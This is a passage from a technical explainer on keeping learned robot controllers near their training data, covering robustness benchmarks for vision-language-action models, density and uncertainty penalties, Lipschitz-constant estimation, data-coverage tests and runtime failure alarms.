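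The standard scores of these models are within four points of each other, but their scores with a changed camera range from 4% to 71%. More recent models do better, though unevenly. *E0.5* (2026) reports 84.4% with a changed camera and 83.7% with a changed starting pose for a model built on networks that represent scenes in three dimensions, compared with 66.4% and 50.3% for the best of the ten models in the 2025 study. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 87.8% of all the changed tasks but only 60.9% of those with a changed camera.

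In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects further. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% on the standard tasks to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks. The arm often reached for the place where the object had been during training, even after Zhou and colleagues removed the object.

A failure is less informative if the new position makes the task impossible. Ide and colleagues therefore moved the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. At these positions, X-VLA's success rate dropped from 97.8% to 22.1%, while π0.5's dropped only from 98.2% to 89.5%.

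The result for π0.5 depended on how often it used a new camera image. In that test, it executed 10 movements between images. With its default of 50, it scored 85.7% on the standard positions and 40.2% on the new ones. Using new images more often removed most of the gap for π0.5 but barely changed the gap for X-VLA.

Further training near the old data can shrink the region in which a model works. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on individual tasks, using demonstrations that never started from the new positions. In one task, success on the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, a drop that tests on the standard positions would have missed because success there stayed at 100%.

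Rewording the instruction had a fairly small effect in 2025 tests, partly because some models ignored the instruction. In one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues asked it for a different object in the same scene, its success rate dropped to almost zero. In 2026, by contrast, Ide and colleagues found that every model they gave the instruction for another task usually carried out that task. Their tasks all shared one scene, so a model could not infer the task from the image alone.

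A model that follows instructions can still fail when they contain irrelevant words. Adding two neutral words lowered the success rate of one version of a small model, SmolVLA, by 76 percentage points. This sensitivity also affects scores on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which accidentally adds technical text such as "view 0 0 100 0" to most instructions. Removing that text raised the same model's score from 7.3% to 59.0% in one group of tasks. The scores of eight of the ten models tested, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, changed by at most 8.2 points, so the accidental text does not explain their large losses.

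*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, wrong readings of the arm's position and delayed commands. Average success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Delayed commands alone cut every model's success rate by at least 40% of its normal value.

Testing one change at a time can miss failures that occur when several changes coincide. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested a model called VLA-JEPA under six mild changes, first separately and then together. The model failed 13% of the combined tests, and in three quarters of those failures it had succeeded under each change separately. It also failed some tasks under a single change but completed them under all six.

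Turning a camera by a few degrees barely changes the physical scene, but it changes almost every pixel. A state can therefore be within centimetres of the training data while its image is far from every training image in the network's input space. These benchmarks show that the policies fail, but not whether they fail because the distance in input space is large or because the policy changes too steeply over a short distance.

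Missing data explain at least a large part of the drop in performance when the camera changes. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares ways of training the same kind of policy. With training images from a single viewpoint, the success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. Adding images of the same states from other viewpoints raised the success rate with the moved camera to 79.8%, and also training the policy to choose consistent actions across views raised it to 87.2%. Success with the original camera did not fall.

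These results all come from simulation, so they do not give failure rates for real robots. They do show that a high score near the training data is a poor predictor of performance a short distance away.

### Keeping the controller where data are dense

One way to keep a controller near its training data is to estimate the data's density P(x, u), which is high where recorded states and inputs are common, and forbid inputs where the density is low. This can fail because the current state and input may be common in the data even though every possible continuation leads away from it. Similarly, a drone may avoid a crash in the next step but already be falling too fast to stop.

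A *Lyapunov density model*, as Kang describes it, takes these continuations into account. It assigns each state and input a number G that satisfies

G(x, u) = the larger of −log P(x, u) and the smallest G(f(x, u), u′) over all next inputs u′

A low G means the machine can stay where the data is dense from then on. The program computes G by starting with G = −log P and applying the formula repeatedly. Each repetition accounts for one more future step.

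Suppose a drone can choose between two inputs. Input A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where the best next input has a density of only 0.01. Input B has a density of 0.2 and leads to a state from which the drone can keep the density at 0.3 or more.

| | −log P | Best G at the next state | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input A | 0.7 | at least 4.6 | at least 4.6 |
| Input B | 1.6 | at most 1.2 | 1.6 |

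If the engineer requires a density of at least 0.1, G can be at most −log 0.1 = 2.3. Only input B meets this limit, although a check of the present density would allow both inputs and rate A as more familiar.

The guarantee follows by induction. If G is at most 2.3 now, the density is at least 0.1, and some next input also has a G of at most 2.3. The controller can choose that input, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. G is therefore a barrier function whose safe set lies where the training data is dense. Most of the computation happens in advance, so the controller has to check only one inequality per step during operation.

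The exact guarantee requires the true density and dynamics, which nobody has. An engineer has to learn G from the same finite data, so G can be wrong in unfamiliar states too. Kang gives a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors, and reports that the method did better than limits on the present density in several simulated tasks.

Even an exact G restricts the machine to behaviour similar to that in the data. If the only route to the goal is missing from the log, the controller cannot take it, which is why the hopper stood still under a strict limit. High density also does not guarantee accuracy or safety. A model can fit badly in a region with plenty of data, and if the log contains many crashes, the states just before a crash may have high density. The engineer therefore still needs a bound on the model's error and a separate safety constraint.

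### Penalising uncertain predictions

Instead of forbidding unfamiliar states, a planner can make them more expensive. It needs an estimate of uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process or the disagreement in an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same data. The planner then minimises

predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how cautious it is. Suppose plan A has a predicted cost of 6 and an uncertainty of 3, while plan B has a predicted cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With κ = 1 the totals are 9 and 8.5, so the planner picks B. With κ = 0.5 they are 7.5 and 8.25, and it picks A.

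If the penalty is at least as large as the prediction error for every plan, it removes the optimiser's curse. The true cost of the chosen plan is then at most its predicted cost plus its penalty. The planner chose it because no other plan has a smaller total, and for any other plan p this total is at most p's true cost plus twice p's penalty. Therefore

true cost of the chosen plan ≤ true cost of p + 2 × penalty of p

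The chosen plan is almost as good as the best plan that stays near the data. But the planner may miss a much better plan through unfamiliar states, because the penalty there is large even where the model is accurate.

The condition on the penalty is hard to guarantee. Models in an ensemble often disagree away from the data, but they can share a mistake. If every model omits air drag and the log contains only slow flight, they may agree on a wrong prediction for 25 metres per second. For a Gaussian process, there is a formula for a valid penalty, but it depends on an RKHS norm that engineers rarely know. In practice, engineers often tune κ until the machine behaves well, and then the inequality above may not hold.

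A planner that is penalized for uncertainty, rather than held to a limit on it, may still choose a highly uncertain action if the model predicts a benefit that outweighs the penalty, and that prediction may itself be wrong.

### Allowing for a shift in advance

For changes that a density limit cannot prevent, such as a change in the wind, an engineer can choose a controller whose cost would remain acceptable if conditions differed somewhat from those in training. As shown earlier, if the cost has Lipschitz constant L and the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions is at most W, the average cost rises by at most L·W.

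Herceg and Antunes use this for linear systems with known dynamics. Their training data are recorded disturbances, such as sequences of wind gusts. With a chosen probability, such as 95%,

average cost in operation ≤ average cost on the training data + L·W + a term for limited data

The last term shrinks as the data set grows, but L·W does not. The guarantee holds on average over controllers drawn from a learned distribution, so all three terms are averages over these controllers.

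L depends on how strongly the controller lets disturbances affect the machine, so an engineer can lower it by accepting worse performance in training. Suppose controller A has a training cost of 1.0 and L = 5, while controller B has a training cost of 1.2 and L = 2. A has the better bound when W is 0.05 (1.25 against 1.3), but B has the better bound when W is 0.1 (1.4 against 1.5). An engineer who allows for the larger shift therefore accepts a higher cost if conditions stay the same.

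This approach avoids the feedback between error and distance because W measures a change in the disturbances, not in the states, and the controller does not change disturbances such as wind. The controller's effect on the states is part of L, which Herceg and Antunes can calculate because they know the dynamics.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated system with two state variables over 10 steps, with W = 0.08. This shift is substantial, since the training disturbances over a whole run had a typical combined size of about 0.09. The bound without L·W was too low for every size of data set. The bound that included L·W held, and the controller designed for the shift also had a lower average cost under the new conditions. Because the researchers chose the shift to stay within W, the experiment supports the calculation but doesn't show that W can be chosen correctly for a real machine.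 If the actual shift is larger than W, the bound can fail.

The method also bounds only an average, so rare runs can still perform very badly. It is hard to extend to nonlinear or unstable systems because L can become so large that even a small W adds a lot to the bound.

Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan (2025), in *L1-DRAC*, try to limit the distribution shift itself. They consider inaccurate models of the dynamics perhaps its most significant source. Their method starts with a known *nominal* system and a policy designed for it, then adds an adaptive controller to counteract the differences between the nominal system and the real one, including random disturbances. The real distribution of states is guaranteed to stay within a tube of distributions, meaning within a certain Wasserstein distance of the nominal distribution at every moment.

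Here the distance follows from the control design rather than from a guess about the environment, and a planner can leave room for it. The engineer still needs a nominal system and a policy that works with that much margin. Even when the Wasserstein distance is small, a few states can be far from the nominal ones, so the tube does not guarantee that every run stays close to the data.

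## Testing the smoothness assumption

Measurements can prove that a proposed Lipschitz constant is too small, but not that it is large enough. The altitude drone's two velocity readings, −4.05 centimetres per second at 9 newtons and +0.95 at 10, rule out every constant below 5 centimetres per second per newton. To confirm a constant of 5, an engineer would have to compare every possible pair of thrusts, and no finite data set contains them all. Keslin (2026) states more generally, in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, that samples can give only a lower bound on the constant unless they include every possible input.

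### What random samples miss

Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is flat except for one triangular spike, 0.001 wide and 0.1 high. The sides of the spike have a slope of 200. A random sample misses the spike with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent samples all miss it with probability

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

In more than a third of attempts, every sample misses the spike, so the data look exactly like data from a constant function, whose Lipschitz constant is 0. About 4,600 samples would reduce this risk to 1%, but if the spike were ten times narrower, the same number of samples would miss it 63% of the time.

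The falling mass from an earlier section has a steep stretch of this kind in the last centimetre above the ground. If the recorded heights are spread evenly over 10 metres, about 0.1% of them are in that centimetre.

Choosing each sample based on the earlier ones does not remove the problem. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, study how to maximize a function whose Lipschitz constant is finite but unknown. They show that any search method, after any number of samples, will miss the maximum of some such function by an arbitrarily large amount with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the constant is known, the error is bounded. To prove a lower bound on that error, they again use spikes, which they consider of little practical interest.

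An engineer needs a reason to believe that steep stretches are wide enough for the measurements to detect. A bound K on the second derivative provides one, because the slope then needs some distance to rise and fall. For example, if exact measurements give the error of the drone model that omits air drag at every whole metre per second up to 25, the steepest slope between neighbouring measurements is 0.00901, between 24 and 25. Within a gap of width 1, the slope can differ from its average by at most K/2. The drag formula gives K = 0.00075, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.00901 + 0.00038 = 0.00939, compared with a true value of 0.009375.

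This proof is valid, but it depends on K, and measurements can confirm neither K nor L. The proof therefore helps the engineer only if K comes from a source other than measurements, as it does here.

### The steepest slope in the data

The simplest estimate of a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two data points:

the largest value of |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ over all pairs

For the error of a learned model, each y is the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one. Without noise, the estimate cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, because that constant bounds the slope between every pair of points. The estimate is usually too low, because it reaches the true value only if a sampled pair lies exactly along the steepest stretch.

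An old remedy is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor. *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (Huang, 2023) traces this to Strongin in 1973. It helps if the data include points from the steep region and the estimate is only slightly too low. If no data points fall on the spike, the estimate is 0, and multiplying it by a safety factor still gives 0.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, estimate the Lipschitz constant from the slopes between all pairs of data points. They fit a smooth density curve to these slopes and use the slope at which the curve drops below a small threshold β as their estimate. Smoothing spreads some density beyond the steepest observed slope, so the estimate can exceed it. They use this method instead of safety factors, which they consider provably unreliable.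 On five test functions of one variable, with β = 0.01, the average estimate was 2 to 7% above the true constant with 100 data points and at most 4% above it with 500. They report no underestimates in these tests.

However, how far the curve extends depends on the smoothing and on β, not on any information in the data about unsampled regions. A sample of 100 points was evidently enough to detect steep stretches in the five test functions.

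Noise breaks the one-sidedness, because two nearby readings can differ through measurement error alone. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, restore it for bounded noise. If outputs can be off by δ and inputs by ζ, they replace each slope with

(|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2δ) / (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + 2ζ)

and use 0 if the result is negative. For example, let two readings differ by 0.4 at inputs 0.1 apart, with δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01. The raw slope is 4, but the measurements prove only a slope of 0.3/0.12 = 2.5. Jin and colleagues count only measurement error in δ. If gusts or other disturbances also change the next state, δ has to cover those too, or the estimate can exceed the true constant.

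The correction makes the test weaker. With δ = 0.05, a difference of less than 0.1 between two readings does not disprove smoothness, so the test would miss the spike of height 0.1 even if samples landed on it.

Normally distributed noise has no bound δ, so Keslin's method for simulations with random outputs takes several readings at each input and averages them. For each candidate constant, it finds the best fit to these averages among functions with that constant. If even the best fit is worse than noise can plausibly explain, the candidate is rejected as too small. The smallest candidate not rejected is a lower bound on the true constant at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. Keslin proves that this bound approaches the true constant as the samples fill the region.

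### How many samples an accurate estimate needs

There are theorems on how quickly such estimates approach the true constant, and all of them buy their result with an extra assumption.

Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the function has continuous second derivatives and that the steepest point lies in the region the data surround. For 1.5 sin(x), whose slope is steepest at 0, it is enough to have data on both sides of 0. With n random samples of a function of d variables, the steepest observed slope is then at least (1 − δ)L − C₀δ, with probability at least

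1 − 3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1))

Here δ is the desired accuracy and κ and C₀ are constants. To halve δ at the same confidence, the engineer needs 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is a factor of 2 for one variable and 2,048 for six. C₀ depends on how fast the slope changes near the steepest point, so an engineer who doesn't know that rate can't use the theorem to calculate how many samples are needed.

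Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, ask how well any method could do. Huang's thesis gives the details. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length M, and all second partial derivatives are at most K. Without noise, a method that estimates the constant to within ε for every such function needs at least

(MK / 20ε)^d

samples, even if it chooses them one at a time. With M = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.05, this is 10^d, or a million samples for six variables.

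With Gaussian noise, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+4). Halving ε for a function of two variables then takes more than 64 times as many samples, compared with 4 times without noise. According to Huang, estimating this single number is asymptotically as hard as estimating all the first derivatives everywhere.

Huang and colleagues also give a method that achieves these rates. It divides the region into small cells, fits a plane to the data in each cell by least squares, and returns the slope of the steepest plane. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of samples, whereas comparing all pairs takes time proportional to the square of that number. A million samples make about 500 billion pairs. In experiments, methods based on pairs needed slightly fewer samples, but the new method took less computing time on every test function. Without K, the method still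 converges as the number of samples goes to infinity, but the engineer cannot tell how close the estimate is to the true value.

The result that Jin and colleagues use needs no second derivatives, but it bounds only the share of pairs that violate a proposed constant. If N independent random pairs all satisfy the constant, and N is at least ln(1/δ)/ε, then with probability 1 − δ at most a share ε of all pairs violates it. For 95% confidence and a share of 1%, 300 pairs are enough. Jin and colleagues conclude that the estimate is close to the true constant, which does not follow. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include a point on the spike, so an estimate of 0 would meet this guarantee although the true constant is 200.

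The same gap affects predictors that estimate L as data arrive. Huang and colleagues prove that the predictions of one such method, a version of Lipschitz interpolation, converge to the true function as data accumulate. This is useful for a controller that learns for a long time, but it does not make the error bound computed from the current data valid.

### The extreme-value method

The planner LMTD-RRT gets its constants from a more ambitious method, which tries to infer from the observed slopes how steep the unobserved ones can be. Knuth and colleagues carry it out as follows:

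1. They draw a batch of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in the batch.
2. They repeat this for many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
3. They fit a *reverse Weibull distribution* to the list. This is a bell-like distribution with an upper endpoint γ, above which no value can occur.
4. They add a margin for the uncertainty of the fit. For 97.5% confidence, it is 1.96 times the standard error of γ.
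5. They check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and reject the estimate if the test fails.

The fitted distribution has the form

probability that a maximum is below w = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β), for w below γ

where α sets the width and β the shape. The idea is that the maxima crowd together as they approach the true constant, and the way they crowd indicates where they must stop. A classical theorem supports this. As the batches grow, the suitably scaled maxima can settle into only three types of distribution. One is the reverse Weibull. The other two, the Gumbel and the Fréchet, have no upper endpoint.

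The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the share of maxima below any given value and the share that the fitted distribution predicts. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the fitted distribution is correct. Knuth and colleagues accept the fit if the p-value is above 0.05. For their two-dimensional system, 1,000 samples gave an endpoint of 0.117, a margin of 0.0007 and a p-value of 0.56. For the quadrotor, a million samples gave 0.205, 0.011 and 0.43.

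A failed test can indicate that the function jumps or that the data are noisy. In either case, slopes between close points have no upper limit, and their maxima tend to have a long upper tail that a reverse Weibull distribution does not fit.

Passing the test shows only that the observed maxima are compatible with some reverse Weibull distribution. For example, if a function has a slope of at most 1 nearly everywhere but a slope of 200 on the spike, 37% of data sets with 1,000 samples contain no sample from the spike. Every batch then comes from the rest of the function, so the maxima may cluster just below 1, the fitted endpoint may be close to 1 with a tiny margin, and the test may pass easily. Drawing more batches from the same 1,000 samples will not reveal the spike. A p-value of 0.56 also does not mean that the endpoint has a 56% chance of being right. The ordinary p-value is too high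 because the engineer fits the distribution to the same maxima that the test uses.

The 97.5% confidence has the same limits. It accounts for the scatter of the fit but assumes that the batches are large enough for the theorem to apply. Knuth and colleagues state that it holds only as the batch size goes to infinity, and nobody knows what batch size is enough for an unknown function. The quadrotor's states and inputs have twelve dimensions in total, so a million samples cover them about as densely as a grid with three points along each axis.

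Researchers still recommend the method. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes an algorithm that needs a Lipschitz constant as prior knowledge, and suggests estimating it from an existing data set this way. It uses the fitted endpoint itself as the estimate, with no margin added. If the errors of the fit are symmetric, that estimate is too low about half the time, even when everything else works.

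The best-known dispute over such estimates concerns CLEVER, a 2018 score for image classifiers. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution to sampled gradients of a network to estimate how much an image must change before its classification can change. Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that CLEVER estimates a bound without proving one. It overstates the safe distance for networks whose outputs are nearly flat at most sampled points but change abruptly in between. Its developers replied with an extension that replaces non-differentiable processing steps with smooth approximations when computing gradients. This addresses one known cause of misleading gradients, but the result is still an estimate from samples.

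### Estimating an RKHS norm

Guarantees for Gaussian processes instead need a bound B on the RKHS norm, and the data again give only a lower limit. The Gaussian process's noise-free prediction has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through a set of exact measurements, so its norm is that limit. In the earlier example, where the function changes by 1 over a distance of 0.1, two readings would prove a norm of at least 10 but not rule out one of 1,000.

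Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) try to estimate the norm from above in *PACSBO*, a variant of SafeOpt. Before tuning starts on the real machine, they run SafeOpt on many artificial functions whose norms are known. At each step, they record the norm of the Gaussian process's prediction and a measure of how densely the trials cover the settings. They train a small neural network to predict the true norm from these records, then use it to choose a proposed value of B during the real tuning.

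A second check then compares B with invented functions. The program generates q random functions that agree with the real measurements to within the noise and otherwise vary at random, and it computes their norms. It accepts B if

B ≥ average norm + (range of possible norms) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2q)

If B is too small, the program generates more random functions. If B is still too small, the program raises it by a safety factor. With 1,000 functions, norms that can vary over a range of 10, and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.43.

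The theorem guarantees that B is then at least the true norm with probability 1 − δ, provided that *the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions*. The coefficients of these functions come from an interval of fixed size, which limits how rough the functions can be. Generating more of them makes their average norm more precise, but it doesn't test whether the machine resembles them. If the machine's performance collapses just beyond the tried settings, the true norm can be far above that average.

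PACSBO reduces the problem by estimating separate norms for the region surrounded by the trials, a somewhat larger region, and the whole space of settings. The true norm may be much smaller on the inner regions, so the algorithm can explore faster there. Tokmak and colleagues report that PACSBO outperformed SafeOpt in simulations, and they used it on a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The 2025 successor, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, uses smaller regions around the trials, and its tests included a real inverted pendulum. These results show that a norm estimated from data can work better in practice than a guessed one, but they cannot show that another machine will satisfy the assumption.

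### Computing a bound for a trained network

The engineer knows the formula for a learned model or policy, but not for the machine. Multiplying the layers' stretch factors, described earlier, gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network without sampling.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be a very loose upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network feeds 10x into two identical hidden units and then subtracts one output from the other. The first layer stretches distances by up to 14.1 and the second by up to 1.41, so the product is 20. But the two outputs always cancel, so the network's true constant is 0.

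A tighter bound has to account for how the units interact. In a common type of network, each hidden unit outputs zero when it is off and passes its input through unchanged when it is on. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and its steepest slope is easy to compute. The largest slope over all patterns is a valid constant, and often far smaller than the product. But 20 units have about a million patterns, and 4,000 units have about 10^1204. Huang notes that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

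Practical methods lie in between. Huang mentions a 2019 method that solves a convex optimisation problem and a 2020 method that uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for problems with on-off choices. Both take a lot of computation. Knuth and colleagues found in 2020 that a method with tight bounds could not handle their networks, which had single hidden layers of up to 4,000 units, and that more scalable methods gave looser bounds. Another shortcut is to compute the network's gradient at many grid points and take the largest. This is quick when the network has few inputs, but it is still only a sample and can miss the steepest point. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews current estimation methods.

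Knuth and colleagues used the extreme-value method to estimate all three constants, although two of them belong to the learned model. Replacing those two estimates with computed bounds would raise the stated confidence from 0.93 to 0.975, but the bounds might be looser, in which case the planner would discard more steps. The third constant, for the error f − g, would still have to come from samples or prior knowledge, because f describes the real machine.

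### Trying to refute a constant from physics

Data can only refute a proposed constant, so an engineer should start with one that is justified in some other way. For the drone model without drag, the drag formula gives 0.0094. Rounding the constant up is safe. Chakrabarty and colleagues prove for their own design method that a controller designed for too large a constant also satisfies the conditions for the true one. If the constant is much too large, however, the method may find no controller.

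The next step is to look for measurements that would contradict the constant. Random samples are a poor choice for this. The drag formula suggests measuring at high speed, where the error is steepest. The two speeds should not be too close together, because noise would then hide the difference, nor too far apart, because the slope would average over gentler stretches. If each reading of the next speed can be off by 0.001 metres per second, the corrected slopes for a correct formula are

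| Pair of speeds (metres per second) | Slope that the readings prove |
| --- | --- |
| 24 and 25 | 0.0070 |
| 23 and 25 | 0.0076 |
| 20 and 25 | 0.0072 |

These figures treat the first speed of each step as exact. None of the pairs refutes 0.0094, as expected. If the actual drag coefficient were more than about 20% above the assumed one, the pair at 23 and 25 would refute 0.0094 on average. An engineer should work out this threshold before the test, because a test that could not have detected a constant twice as large gives little support.

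When no formula shows where the steepest place is, the engineer can use data to look for it. If the slope between two points is s, at least one of the two halves between them has a slope of s or more, since s is the average of their slopes. The engineer can therefore measure at the midpoint and repeat with the steeper half, finding steeper and steeper pairs until noise hides the difference. In 2023, Huang knew of no method that chose its samples to estimate a Lipschitz constant. Halving cannot find a spike whose two ends look flat, so the engineer should also measure wherever the physics may change, such as near the ground, at the limits of a motor, or where a joint starts to slip. Such tests can be dangerous on a real machine, and a simulator can replace it only if it reproduces the effect.

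Testing can continue during operation, because every new transition can be paired with every recorded one. Jin and colleagues use this to detect that a group of vehicles is not behaving as a data set predicts. If no trajectory within the cones and the noise limits fits the new measurements, the constant, the noise limits or the assumption that the system is the same must be wrong. In their simulation, the test never detected a wrong model with small data sets, because the cones were too wide, but it did so more often with larger ones.

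A constant that survives all this is still an assumption, so a published guarantee should include what happens if it is twice as large. The effect varies widely among examples from earlier sections:

| Guarantee and assumed constant | As stated | If the constant is twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight-line model, 0.19 | error at most 0.186 | error at most 0.256 |
| LMTD-RRT for the quadrotor, 0.216 | trusted radius above 1.28 × the training error | above 1.76 × the training error |
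| Path tracking with ρ = 0.8 and e = 0.01, 0.1 | deviation at most 0.1 | no limit |
| Drone policy, 20 for the MPC expert | thrust error at most 3 newtons | up to 3.4 newtons |

The drone's MPC program tolerates errors of only 3 newtons, so the last guarantee would be lost. If the error at recorded states reaches the permitted 2 newtons, the guarantee holds only when the expert's constant is at most 20.05, barely above the estimate of 19.9. The largest error measured at those states was 1.92 newtons, which raises the limit to about 23.6. For the guarantee to hold at a constant of 40 with an equally good fit, Alsmeier and colleagues would need a dispersion of 0.0166 instead of 0.0222, which would take about 2.2 million recorded states instead of 1.2 million.

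## Testing the proximity assumption

The proximity assumption is easier to test than the smoothness assumption because an engineer can measure the distance between the training points and the states a machine reaches. But engineers cannot test every state before deployment, and for some inputs, such as camera images, it is unclear how to measure distance.

### Measuring coverage before deployment

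The engineer first has to specify the operating region, for example altitudes from 20 to 30 metres and vertical speeds of up to 5 metres per second in either direction. Let d(x) be the distance from a state x to the nearest training point. The dispersion is the largest value of d in the region. If x moves by τ, d(x) changes by at most τ, so d has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If no state is farther than τ from a point of some grid, then

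largest d on the grid ≤ dispersion ≤ largest d on the grid + τ

For this region, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 10,201 points, and τ is about 0.071. If the largest d on the grid is 0.30, the dispersion is at most 0.371. This calculation proves the bound because it doesn't require estimating the constant.

In twelve dimensions, a grid with ten points along each axis has a trillion points. The engineer can instead measure d at random points. If 3,000 of them all lie within b of the data, then with 95% confidence less than 0.1% of the region's volume lies more than b from the data. However, a spherical gap of radius 0.25 in a twelve-dimensional unit cube fills less than a ten-millionth of the cube, so 3,000 random points would almost certainly miss it.

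Knuth and colleagues avoid this computation, because the dispersion of their trusted domain is at most the radius of its balls.

Dispersion also does not measure how well the data cover conditions missing from the state, even when it is small. If every logged flight took place on a calm day, the log may cover altitudes and speeds well but include no flights in wind.

Regulators ask for evidence of coverage in general terms. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the intended operating conditions and show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions. The EU's AI Act (2024) will require "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems, including safety components in road traffic and in gas or electricity supply, once those rules apply. Neither document sets a maximum dispersion.

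### Why a held-out test set misses gaps

The usual test in machine learning is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the error on the part set aside. If the drone's log contains only thrusts between 5 and 15 newtons, so does any random part of it. The model can have a tiny error on this test and still be badly wrong at 20 newtons.

Random selection also makes the test too easy within the log. The drone records 20 states per second, so almost every held-out state has training neighbours from a fraction of a second earlier or later. Holding out whole flights removes these near-duplicates. Holding out a whole condition, such as every flight above 12 newtons, shows how much the error grows across such a gap.

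*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) holds out data in this way to test failure detectors for robots. It removes single tasks, then new combinations of familiar objects and movements, and finally whole skills, such as pushing a button. Such tests reveal weaknesses only for the gaps someone thought to create.

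### What closed-loop trials add

Running the controller on the machine tests it in the states that its own errors lead to, which a held-out test set cannot do. If the controller fails in a fraction p of runs, then n independent runs all succeed with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of n runs without a failure is less than 5% if the failure rate p is above about 3/n. So after n runs without a failure, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one of the n runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

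For example, the copied drone policy from the first section stayed within its permitted error in all 100 simulated flights. If those flights were independent, the policy would exceed the limit in less than 3% of such flights. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million flights without a failure.

Repeated runs may not be independent. In the 2022 hardware tests described earlier, a small quadrotor flew 20 plans three times each and never left its tubes. Treating all 60 flights as independent gives an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate. But if success depends mainly on the plan, there are only 20 independent results, and the limit for a new plan is 14%.

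The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the trials took place in calm weather and 2% of later flights meet strong gusts, the drone could crash on every gusty flight without contradicting the trial results. Trial flights made before a change to the controller also no longer count towards the bound, because they tested a different closed loop.

An engineer can test proximity directly by recording the largest distance to the training data in each trial run. If 300 independent runs all stay within a distance r, then with 95% confidence less than 1% of runs under the same conditions would go farther. The engineer does not need to observe any failures, and the result does not depend on how smooth the dynamics are.

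### Alarms during operation

A program can also check proximity while the machine is running and hand over control to a person or a simpler controller when the state is too unfamiliar. The most direct check measures the distance to the nearest training point, but it requires storing and searching all the training data. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a version of this check on a vision-language-action model, which they represented at each step with 6,144 numbers. The check needed 3 gigabytes of memory and took 13 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor it took 369 milliseconds, almost all of the 400 milliseconds between the policy's decisions.

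It is cheaper to summarise the data by a density. The simplest choice is a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each quantity varies and which ones vary together. The alarm then uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, whose square is

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where z is the present state. On the same graphics processor this took 0.4 milliseconds. A single Gaussian can miss gaps, however. If half the drone's recorded thrusts are near 5 newtons and half near 25, the mean is 15, so the Mahalanobis distance is zero at a thrust that nobody recorded. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes an alarm for humanoid robots that uses a mixture of several distributions and measures the distance to the nearest one.

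Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also trigger an alarm, but not if they all make the same mistake. Schoellig and colleagues list this disagreement as a way to estimate the uncertainty of learned dynamics models in reinforcement learning.

For policies that use images, most recent alarms measure distance in the network's *internal features*, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the features just before the last layer. Its policies generate actions from random noise, which also changes the features, so it computes the features with one fixed noise sample. It then calculates a separate Mahalanobis distance for each action in the chunk and uses the largest.

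VLA-FAIL adds a second score to its proximity score, measuring how much consecutive plans differ where they overlap. The plans overlap because the policy plans more actions than it executes before its next observation. If they keep differing for the same time steps, the policy is probably failing or about to fail. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

### How well the alarms work on robots

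Seligmann and colleagues tested these alarms on a real robot with two policies, X-VLA and π0.5. The table shows the share of failed runs that triggered an alarm and, in parentheses, the share of successful runs that did.

| Task | X-VLA, feature distance | X-VLA, both alarms | π0.5, feature distance | π0.5, both alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks | 7% (0%) | 52% (0%) | 3% (0%) | 82% (14%) |
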